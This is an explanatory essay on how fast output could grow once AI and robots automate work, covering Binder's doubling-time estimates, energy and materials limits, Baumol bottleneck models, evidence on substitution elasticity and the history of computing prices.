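The table gives continuously compounded annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the two highest levels. He starts most of his later adjustments from the emergency level with central costs, where the exact rate is 0.788 a year and output doubles in 10.6 months. Results for other rich countries are broadly similar. With free labour and current use of equipment, coarser data give annual rates of 0.39 for Germany, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France.

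In the central case, a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. A server with eight AI chips, plus its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130. Binder says the server pays for itself in about a week, but by his figures, with workers earning $70,000 a year, it would take about two and a half weeks. The growth rates already reflect the longer time.

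The tenfold case covers only part of the uncertainty about computing. The number of workers per server depends on the assumption that a human brain performs 10^15 computations a second, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. At 10^18, the highest figure Restrepo cites, a server would cost about $47 for every dollar of yearly wages it replaced, so nobody would build it. Binder, replying to readers as djbinder, accepts that a thousandfold higher cost could slow growth considerably. He expects falling costs to solve the problem soon, but that relies on technical progress, which his calculation otherwise leaves out.

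Growth at this rate would depend much more on concrete, steel and machine tools than on chips. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots would make up 1.4% and data centres only 0.5%.

This change in the mix also helps explain how the economy could double every year with so much less capital per unit of output than today. Equipment in Binder's economy runs for longer hours, and the economy has almost none of the housing, shops and hospitals that make up much of today's capital.

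In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses "output" to mean physical production. He does not convert it into GDP, because automation would drastically change the prices needed for the conversion. The distinction matters a great deal until every industry is growing at the same rate, because before then some industries double in months and others in years.

### Raw materials and energy

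Rapid growth would force mines into poorer deposits, where each tonne takes more equipment to extract. If all mining and drilling needed ten times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.320, and output would double every 26 months. Most of that loss comes from oil and gas. If only copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining became twenty times as expensive, the rate would fall only to 0.751.

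Copper is probably the tightest constraint among the bulk metals. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would have to use ore of about 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, copper is bound up in the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the parts would be bulkier. These estimates come from appendices that Binder wrote with heavy help from the AI model Claude and describes as less polished than the main text.

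Oil is a more immediate problem. The world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building a second economy of today's size would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that expanding the economy fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. The fuel supply behind the 10.6-month figure would therefore last only one or two doublings. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

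| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

Four hours of batteries would not keep a solar-powered economy running overnight, so the last figure is probably too high. A real grid would combine several sources and need transmission lines and backup, which Binder does not model. On his own numbers, 17 or 18 months is a better guide to sustained growth than 10.6 months, even without allowing for construction time or consumption.

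Sunlight sets a more distant limit. Shulman says people now use about 10^13 watts, while about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of it would supply a thousand times present use, enough for each person to have 50,000 AI systems that run on as little power as a human brain. Using much more would overheat the planet, since nearly all that energy ends up as heat. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so an economy that doubled every year and used energy in proportion to its output would reach this limit in about a decade.

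### Construction time and consumption

Equipment adds nothing to output until it is in place. Suppose each unit of capital can produce a units of new capital a year, and new capital starts work after a delay of τ years. The growth rate then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

The delay matters more when growth is faster, because more growth is missed during the wait. If productivity, a, is 0.8, a six-month delay cuts growth from 0.80 to 0.59, and doubling a to 1.6 would then raise growth only to 0.98. Better machines help less when construction takes longer. With a two-year delay, the same doubling would raise growth from 0.38 to 0.54.

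In Binder's full model, a two-year delay for buildings and none for equipment reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.49. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could build most structures in three to six months. The average delay would be about half the construction time, because the last materials arrive just before the building opens.

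His summary for the emergency level assumes a delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and adds the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy twice as capital-intensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
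| Households consume part of output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The last row uses the Ramsey model, a standard theory in which people save in order to consume more later:

growth = (von Neumann rate − δ) / η

The discount rate δ measures people's impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. The figures in the table correspond to δ of about 10% a year and η of about 1.5. Other saving behaviour would give other results. Binder estimates that the economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output.

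He thinks competition makes heavy reinvestment likely. If two countries start equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one consumes half its output, the other will produce about twice as much after two years. The argument is good when applied to countries in an arms race, but weaker for a country whose rivals are also consuming. People who expect to become many times richer also have less reason to save.

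The summary is also too optimistic about energy. Binder doubles mining costs to account for both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, but his model of that switch gives growth of 0.45 to 0.50, well below 0.70. With similar delays and the same saving rule, those lower rates give a doubling time of roughly three to three and a half years.

### The years before the steady pace

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to grow at these rates. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest route from today's mix to the right one. He uses a simpler model with 71 sectors and does not let consumption fall below its present level.

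Machinery and metal production would double within months, because they start from a small base. Electricity and other utilities would be the slowest-growing of the important industries, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single indicator of the economy's size, since all production needs energy.

With plants running at the emergency level and no construction delays, utilities would double after 2.4 years, double again by 3.8 years and reach eight times their present size by 4.9 years. At current levels of use, the first doubling would take 4.3 years. With a half-year construction delay and half of GDP going to investment, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even at the emergency level, and the second another 2.3 years. If investment were 30% of GDP and the delay a full year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

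Doubling output in 4.3 years requires average growth of about 17% a year, well below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. The next doubling, at 35% a year, would pass that threshold. Growth would also speed up over the first few years, which the average doesn't show.

Higher saving would shorten the wait only up to a saving rate of about 70%, above which the capital-goods industries could not expand fast enough to use the extra investment. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, because people still need most of the buildings and houses are of little use for making factories.

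In Binder's simplest model, total output would double in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, into a separate automated sector. If they put in only 0.1%, it would take about twelve years. The sector grows exponentially, so starting with less than a hundredth of the investment means waiting for only a few more doublings of the sector.

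These timelines start at full automation and assume that a planner with perfect information directs every investment. Real firms would misjudge demand and take time to learn how to build automated factories, which would slow the transition. But the economy may shift a long way towards machinery and electricity production before full automation arrives, which would leave less of the transition to complete.

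### Cheaper methods and learning

In the calculation so far, machines use the production methods of 2017, which firms designed for expensive workers who need offices, lighting and seats. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes the equipment and services that exist only for the workforce. With the shortest construction times he considers feasible, this raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, enough to double output in about nine and a half months. The rate would rise further, to between 1.28 and 1.41, if every plant moved closer to the standard of the best, firms built cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and machine labour replaced some of the other equipment.

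Some old production methods would also become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people per tonne of steel but needed less machinery. Since then, industry has saved labour by adding capital, and the von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved. When Binder lets each product use the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and adds most of the other changes, growth reaches as much as 1.84 a year. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, at which output would double every four to eight months.

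Removing offices is the most certain of these changes, as Binder says. The limits on cheaper equipment are Claude's engineering estimates and are not based on data. Binder bases the labour estimate on studies of small wage changes, and extrapolates from them to machine labour costing about 8% of a worker's present wage. He has not recalculated the effects of resource depletion for the new mix of methods.

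Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar starting speed with a different argument. They expect industry to expand in three stages: AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace those workers, and finally very small machines take over production. They tentatively estimate that a self-copying robot population would first double in around a year with current physical technology, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. They call the work a rough research note, and their estimate measures the number of robots rather than output.

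They think the first stage could multiply physical output by about ten, even without better robots. This combines a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs. The tripling looks too high. Binder calculates that the best tenth of factories produce at least 50% more per unit of input than the average, and that AI could close only about a third of that gap, which would raise productivity by little more than a tenth.

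Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as producers learn. If robots take half as much effort to make, their growth rate doubles. Experience in other industries, where costs fell as production grew, suggests that this effort would halve after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If the first doubling takes a year, the ten doublings that would bring energy use to Shulman's limit take seven and a half years when the effort halves every five doublings, about five and a half when it halves every three, and two when it halves with each one. In the fastest case, the last doubling would take less than a day, which is faster than fruit flies can double their numbers.

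### Chip factories

Critics of this case mostly dispute how fast chip production can grow. Chip factories take a long time to build, and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits are hard to produce quickly. Even a very large increase in spending might not double the industry's output every year.

The study's author, writing as djbinder, replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers could make up for long lead times by starting more factories earlier. The third part of the series includes a separate delay for bringing new chip factories into operation, as well as the 90 days it takes to make an advanced chip. He assumes AI would shorten both to about a third of their current length. With such delays included for every industry, the growth rate is still 0.68 a year. But he leaves out waiting lists for equipment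 because he says they reflect demand rather than production time. He also says that he has not studied chips in detail and that one of his broader sectors could hide a bottleneck.

In Binder's model, an input that makes up a small share of capital can still limit growth, because production uses inputs in fixed proportions. If every machine needs a chip and chip output can grow by only 10% a year, the number of machines can eventually grow by only 10% a year too, however cheap the chips are. Growth in the number of machines therefore depends on how fast chip production can expand and how many spare chips the economy has at the start.

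On Binder's central estimate, the economy would start with plenty of computing power. If eight chips can do the work of 130 people, the 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026 could replace about 240 million workers, more than the US workforce. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing power, the same chips would replace only 2.4 million, and the shortage of computing power would begin at once. The stock of computing power is growing faster than Binder's economy would, but some of that growth comes from better chips. With technology fixed, all the growth would have to come from more factories. Producers might avoid the shortage of advanced lithography machines by using older equipment to make chips with larger transistors, though those chips would need more electricity for the same work.

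Shulman answers general doubts about construction by arguing, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that a society with a thousand times as many robot workers can build a thousand times as many power plants, just as today's population builds far more than the roughly 10 million humans and other hominids of prehistory did. The same argument addresses a shortage of workers to build chip factories, but extra workers don't shorten the long sequence of steps in making a chip, which have to happen one after another.

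### What the estimates take for granted

Every doubling time here assumes that machines can do all the work needed to produce more machines. The growth rate would be the same if people remained the only doctors, lawyers and babysitters, because those jobs are not part of that work. If people still had to do one in twenty of the tasks involved in making machines, Binder argues, workers freed from the other tasks could move into those, and production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This requires that people can learn the remaining tasks and live where the work is. Twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings, so the economy would have to automate the remaining tasks within several years to keep up its pace.

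Assuming unchanged technology makes the estimates too low if AI systems also improve production methods, which Binder expects them to do within a few doublings. The official figures for wear also make the estimates too low, because they include machines that firms scrap when better ones appear, which would not happen if technology stood still. But Binder assumes that equipment wears out no faster when it runs day and night. If wear rose in proportion to use, growth would be about 0.025 a year lower at the emergency level and 0.09 lower at the theoretical maximum.

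Such growth would also depend on whether people allowed it. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder and Shulman both expect regulation to delay growth rather than prevent it, because any country that permitted automated industry could become far richer than its neighbours. Shulman gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai by offering investors favourable conditions. But a small country that tried this with robots would at first have to import its chips and machine tools, so the countries that make them would have some control over how fast it could start.

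## The case that hard-to-automate tasks hold growth down

An economy could double about once a year, but only if machines did every job needed to copy all its machines. Many economists expect people to keep some of those jobs for decades. They argue that these jobs would then limit how fast the economy grows, because output depends on many different tasks, and doing more of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

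Aghion, Jones and Jones set out a widely used version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has lasted at least 200 years, from spinning machines through steam and electricity to computer chips. In a Cobb–Douglas production function, each task that machines take over would raise capital's weight, α, and so speed up long-run growth. This is hard to reconcile with the Kaldor facts, which are that growth and income shares stayed steady as automation advanced.

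One explanation, which Aghion and colleagues credit to the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues' own explanation is that automated tasks come to account for a smaller share of the economy.

### The Baumol effect

From here on, s stands for the elasticity of substitution instead of the saving rate. Suppose one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another. If s is 1, buyers use about 10% more of it relative to the other, and its share of spending stays the same. If s is 0.3, they use only about 3% more, so its share falls.

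When s is below one, automating a task makes it cheap, and buyers then spend most of what they save on tasks that have not become cheaper. In 1967 the economist William Baumol described this tendency of slowly improving activities to take a growing share of spending, now called the Baumol effect or "cost disease". Farming, the classic example of a fast-improving activity, has become enormously more productive, and its share of GDP and employment has fallen towards zero. Growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and colleagues put it.

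An invented economy shows how quickly this happens. Half of its spending goes to cognitive tasks and half to physical tasks, and s is 0.5. The quantity of physical work is fixed at 1, while AI increases the quantity of cognitive work, X. Output is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/X + 0.5)

| Cognitive work, X | Output | Cognitive share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 20% |
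| 8 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 16 | 1.88 | 6% |

If cognitive work grew with compute and doubled every nine months, these four doublings would take three years. Output would rise by 33% in the first nine months and by 6% in the last nine, and it would never reach twice its starting level, however much cognitive work grew. Under the Cobb–Douglas function, every doubling of cognitive work would add 41% to output. The doubling times of 10 to 20 months in the earlier worked example depend on the Cobb–Douglas function.

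Growth can continue if machines keep moving into new tasks. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, each newly automated task adds to capital's share of income, while the growing stock of machines reduces it. The two forces can balance if firms automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. In the authors' example, capital's share then settles at about one third, even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks. With a fixed workforce and no other technical progress, output grows at

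g_Y = θ / (1 − s)

If s is 0.3 and θ is 1.7% a year, output grows by 2.4% a year and doubles every 29 years. To double output in five years, firms would have to automate about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. To double it every year, they would have to automate 38%. Chip speed is not in the formula, so faster chips would shorten the doubling time only if they helped machines take over new tasks sooner and investment kept pace.

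### How far output can rise

If some tasks stay with people, output has a ceiling. Let a be the share of spending that goes to the tasks AI will take over, measured before it does so. Set the starting quantity of every task, and of output, to 1. If X is the quantity of automated tasks and Z the quantity of all others, then

Y = [a X^(−(1−s)/s) + (1−a) Z^(−(1−s)/s)]^(−s/(1−s))

Suppose that the automated tasks become free, so that X grows without limit. Because its exponent is negative, the first term shrinks to zero. If nothing else changes, Z is still 1 and output reaches

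Y = (1−a)^(−s/(1−s))

This ceiling is low partly because the people who used to do the automated tasks now do nothing. If they and their equipment move to the remaining tasks, and are as productive there as those already doing them, Z rises to 1/(1−a). Substituting that into the equation gives

Y = (1−a)^(−1/(1−s))

The production function of Aghion and colleagues has the same property, because it divides the whole workforce among the tasks that machines can't yet do. The table shows both ceilings as multiples of starting output, with the number of doublings in brackets.

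| s | Share automated, a | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 (1.0) | 4 (2.0) |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10 (3.3) | 100 (6.6) |
| 0.25 | 50% | 1.26 (0.3) | 2.5 (1.3) |
| 0.25 | 90% | 2.15 (1.1) | 22 (4.4) |

Moving workers makes a large difference, especially when machines do most of the work. Binder estimates that output could grow twentyfold if people still did one task in twenty. This is the extreme case of the second formula, where s is zero. If s is 0.3, the same reallocation would allow output to grow 72-fold.

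The ceilings limit how many times output can double, but not how fast it doubles. Output might double once within a year and then return to slow growth. At the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks or machines take those tasks over.

### Free cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the first formula to the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software makes up about 2% of GDP. If AI made it free and unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2% with s at 0.5, and by less than 1% with s at 0.3, their preferred value.

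They also consider cognitive work as a whole, which they take to be half of all labour and therefore a third of GDP. If the elasticity s is 0.3, an infinite supply of cognitive work would raise GDP by only 18% by their figure, or 19% by exact calculation. If s is 0.75, GDP would rise to 3.4 times its starting level, so the result depends heavily on s.

The 18% figure leaves out two adjustments that an actual economy would make. Former office workers would take physical jobs, doubling the number of physical workers. Investors would then add machines and buildings until capital had grown by the same proportion as output. The table gives GDP as a multiple of its starting level, assuming that capital, cognitive labour and physical labour each start with a third of income.

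| Adjustment to free cognitive work | s = 0.25 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Office workers take physical jobs | 1.39 | 1.48 | 2.0 |
| Capital also grows in step with output | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

With both adjustments, free cognitive work allows between one and two doublings of output. If cognitive labour earned 45% of income and physical labour 20%, as in the earlier worked example, output could rise to at most 5.4 times its starting level, or 2.4 doublings, at an s of 0.3. These figures assume that an accountant can learn to do a plumber's job as well as a plumber, and workers who switched would need years of training. But if people can change jobs, output could rise a lot even with a low elasticity.

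### Calibrating the model to past automation

Jones and Tonetti let workers move in their main model, which they fit to US data from 1950 onwards. They use the term "weak link" for every task that output depends on, because a shortage of any one limits production. They describe the results as preliminary.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how far each was automated in different decades. For the private business sector, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. They infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the list of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost, because machines would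 have kept improving only at the same tasks, which would have mattered less and less.

This conclusion depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. Halving the measured pace of automation reduces the lower bound on the gap between machines and people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The researchers plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are.

To project future growth, they add a feedback loop to the model in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They then simulate two economies, one in which automation continues at its historical pace and one in which machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

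If the historical pace continues, growth in output per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are just 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always keep 3% of them.

The computer-industry version is much faster. Growth per person passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, slides, May 2026) gives higher figures for this version, with growth per person reaching 13% by 2040. At that rate, with the model's population growing by 1% a year, total output would double about every five years. The simulation is meant as an extreme case. Its growth rate starts above 4% a year, about twice what the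 United States recorded in 2025.

The slow version depends on the value of s more than the smooth curves suggest. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number. Below 1, growth approaches a steady rate, and above 1 it keeps accelerating. They give a rough formula for it:

feedback ≈ (0.5% + θ / (1−s)) / 3%

The 0.5% is their assumption about how fast people improve at their own tasks, and the 3% is present growth in total output. In the slow version, with θ at 1.7% and s at 0.3, the result is 0.95, just under 1. This implies that output per person would grow 19% a year in the very long run, though it would take more than a century to get near that rate. With s at 0.5, the result is 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even at the historical pace of automation.

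The slow simulation is based on the past speed of automation, whereas the question here is how fast output could grow once AI has taken over cognitive work and AI workers multiply with compute. For that question, the ceiling of one to two and a half doublings is more relevant. Growth after that depends on how soon machines can do the physical tasks.

### If physical work takes longer

Many physical tasks that people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, are harder for machines than calculations that people find difficult. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds it to Restrepo's theory, in which compute eventually does all the work that growth requires. The paper divides work into a cognitive and a physical task and assumes that the physical one takes far more compute.

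In his numerical example, replacing an hour of human cognitive work takes 10^14 computer operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21. Compute grows by 22% a year, so there is enough to do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. People keep the physical jobs for the roughly 80 years between those dates.

The 80 years follow mainly from the slow growth of compute. If compute doubled every nine months, it would cover the ten-millionfold difference in computing requirements in about 17 years. The starting date is even less certain, because Bara's units are inconsistent. His introduction puts the world's computing capacity at 10^22 operations a second, but the example uses 10^22 operations a year. With the per-second figure, there would be enough compute to automate physical work after about six years instead of 92. The example also assumes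 only 500,000 workers. With the world's 3.6 billion workers and the corrected units, reaching that point would take about 50 years at Bara's growth rate, or 11 if compute doubled every nine months.

Bara's main result doesn't depend on those dates. If no amount of compute can do some essential physical task, workers keep a positive share of income forever. But his example uses the Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, so s is 1 and output has no ceiling. With physical labour fixed and compute doubling every nine months, output would double every 18 months for as long as the gap lasted. With the same starting shares and an s of 0.5, output would double at most once, or twice if the cognitive workers moved into physical jobs. A long delay in automating physical work therefore slows growth severely only if physical and cognitive work are poor substitutes.

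### Evidence on the elasticity

No one has measured s for the whole economy at the level of single tasks, but economists have often estimated a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a mean of 0.3 from a survey by Gechert and colleagues, a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young. They treat these estimates as upper limits for s because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. As further support, they point to the decline in computers' share of income since 2000.

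The ceiling on output varies widely across this range. If cognitive work that made up a third of GDP became free and no worker moved to other tasks, output would rise by 19% at an s of 0.3 and by 158% at 0.7. The estimates also come from modest changes in wages and prices, but the ceiling formula applies them to tasks that become free, and nobody has observed how buyers behave under conditions so different from today's.

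Software development offers a more direct test, because programmers adopted AI early and their work passes through a fixed series of stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared the two groups' output. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

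| Stage of production | Output relative to developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | × 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | × 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | × 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | × 1.5 |
| Released versions | × 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between the stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, the pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows.

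Their data on four app marketplaces show a similar loss between the release of apps and their use. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of apps in the three months after their launch has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

The study is good evidence that an enormous increase in one task can have a small effect on the final product. The figure of 0.25 is less certain. Lines of code may overstate the gain, because AI-written code can be longer than necessary, and counting releases may understate it, because each release may contain more than it used to. The study has no direct measure of quality and little data on software that companies write for their own use. Its data also come from a period when most firms still used their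 pre-AI review procedures. An agent that could check and release its own work would remove the human stage, which is different from substituting more easily for it.

In an older example, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, and explains that reading scans is only one part of the job. When a machine does one part of a job cheaply, the other parts can become more valuable. The example shows that automation can leave a profession larger than before, but not what would happen if machines took over the whole job.

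### When no essential task remains human

Supporters of rapid growth often reply that the bottleneck argument addresses a different question. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman complained that many objections to explosive growth deny the premise that AI and robots can do every job. If machines can do every job, there are no tasks left that need humans and so hold growth down.

The models support him on this point. Restrepo's theorem that output eventually grows at the rate of compute holds for any s. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines can do everything. Jones writes that a large acceleration requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links", so the acceleration comes later. The disagreement is mainly about when machines will take over the last tasks that matter, and the reply is decisive only after they have.

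Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people seem likely to do for several more decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs would then be the weak links.

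The post is right that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of the recent progress in AI. Its argument about robots is weaker because it takes a trend in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete and extends it to physical work, then cites two robotics papers as signs that software can make up for clumsy hardware.

Binder's growth rate does not depend on automating jobs such as kindergarten teaching, but those jobs still count towards GDP. Suppose that 40% of spending goes to services that only people provide and that don't grow, while the other 60% goes to machine-made products whose output grows by 70% a year. GDP then grows by 42% a year. If the human services rose to 90% of spending, GDP growth would fall to 7%, even though machine production was still growing by 70%.

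Investment limits how much the Baumol effect in consumption can slow growth. If an economy put half its output into new machines, at least half its spending would always go to machine-made products, and GDP would grow by at least 35% a year. The effect would be strongest in an economy that had stopped investing heavily and was spending its wealth on human company and care.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, complain that many objections to explosive growth come without numbers. They offer a calculation of their own in which AI systems can replace workers throughout the economy. Hardware prices and technology stay constant, and investment pays for both AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

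$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

The hardware needed to replace a worker would cost an estimated $15,000 at current prices, assuming a human brain performs 10^15 computations a second. That cost meets the condition if people save at least 20% of income, which is normal for rich countries. If replacing a worker took a thousand times as much computation, no saving rate would be high enough.

This calculation uses the Cobb–Douglas function and assumes that AI can do any worker's job, so, like Shulman's reply, it applies only under full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu write that standard models predict explosive growth when AI can do "a majority or all" of the economy's tasks. That claim is too strong for a bare majority, because with s at 0.25 and half of all work automated, output can't rise beyond 2.5 times its starting level even if every freed worker moves to the remaining tasks. Erdil and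 Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they list production bottlenecks among their reasons for doubt.

### Replies that allow for some human work

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could be explosive for a while without full automation. Output could rise fast enough if machines took over many tasks within a short period, even if it later levelled off. Under the ceiling formula, output could rise 22-fold if 90% of work were automated, s were 0.25 and freed workers moved to the remaining tasks. Over ten years, that is 36% a year, above the 30% threshold. If the freed workers stayed idle, output would rise only 2.15-fold, or 8% a year. A temporary burst would therefore depend on how quickly people could retrain and on whether machines took over 90% of the work within ten years.

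Trammell, in his interview with Epoch AI, questions whether work divides into separate tasks. He describes a colleague who had to write him an email and then discuss the same subject with him on a call. An AI model could have written the email faster, but she would have needed extra time to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. A study that rated each task on its own would count half her work as automatable and predict that her productivity would double, but she would gain nothing until AI could also take the call.

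If many jobs are like this, the effects of AI will come later and more suddenly than task-based models predict. That supports the economists' caution about the near term. But it weakens any forecast that extends a smooth historical rate of automation, because a long period with little effect could end abruptly once AI can do the last connected part of many jobs.

Another difficulty is that most of these models keep a fixed list of tasks or goods, whereas new products could remove weak links that machines can't strengthen. A drug that prevented dementia, for example, would reduce the need for night-time care without any robot learning to provide it. Such changes could come while people still did much of the economy's work. In their main model, Jones and Tonetti treat inventions only as better procedures for existing tasks. They say a version in which people invent new varieties of goods gave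 many of the same predictions, but they left a full treatment to future research.

Official GDP could miss much of the benefit from such a drug, for the reason Trammell's horse economy illustrates. This applies at any level of automation. People could then gain far more from AI than the growth figures showed, while GDP still took decades to double.

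## What cheaper chips have done for output so far

Arithmetic was the first kind of cognitive work that machines took over completely. Clerks once did long calculations by hand, and computers now do them for almost nothing. This history is a small test of how output responds when one kind of thinking becomes abundant. Since the 1940s the price of computation has fallen by a factor of more than a hundred billion, yet growth in rich countries has not risen to match. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth has slowed in many rich countries since the mid-2000s.

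### The price of a computation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest price record, with prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to personal computers. Its unit of computing is roughly what a person can calculate by hand in one second. At that rate, adding two five-digit numbers takes seven seconds and multiplying them takes 80. A million units took 278 hours by hand and cost about $460 in 2006 prices. On a typical machine of 1900–1939, the same work cost $92. By 2006 it cost about $6 × 10⁻¹¹, roughly one seven-trillionth of the cost by hand.

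Almost all of the fall came after 1945, when electronic computers replaced mechanical ones. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the record to 2022 with prices for ordinary processors and for graphics chips, which do many calculations at once and now run most AI models.

| Period | Hardware | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
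| 1945–55 | Computers | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | Computers | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | Computers | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | Computers | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | Computers | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 46% | 14 months |
| 2005–15 | Processors | 19% | 40 months |
| 2015–22 | Processors | 3% | 21 years |
| 2006–15 | Graphics chips | 28% | 25 months |
| 2015–22 | Graphics chips | 17% | 44 months |

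The table converts both studies' logarithmic rates into ordinary annual changes. Coyle and Hampton use base-10 logarithms and label the results as percentages, which makes the falls look less than half as fast as they were. Their figure for processors after 2015 also averages four very different results. The price kept falling by roughly 10% a year on tests of how much work a processor does in a given time, but it rose on one test of how fast a processor finishes a single task.

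In a later paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), Nordhaus puts the fall in the price of computation at 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. That figure fits his price series only if it means that a dollar bought 53% more computation each year, which is a fall in price of about 35% a year.

The cost of computation fell faster than the cost of its components. Kenneth Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* estimates that the cost of making a transistor, the switch from which chips are built, fell by an average of 20–30% a year over the long run. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law alone would imply.

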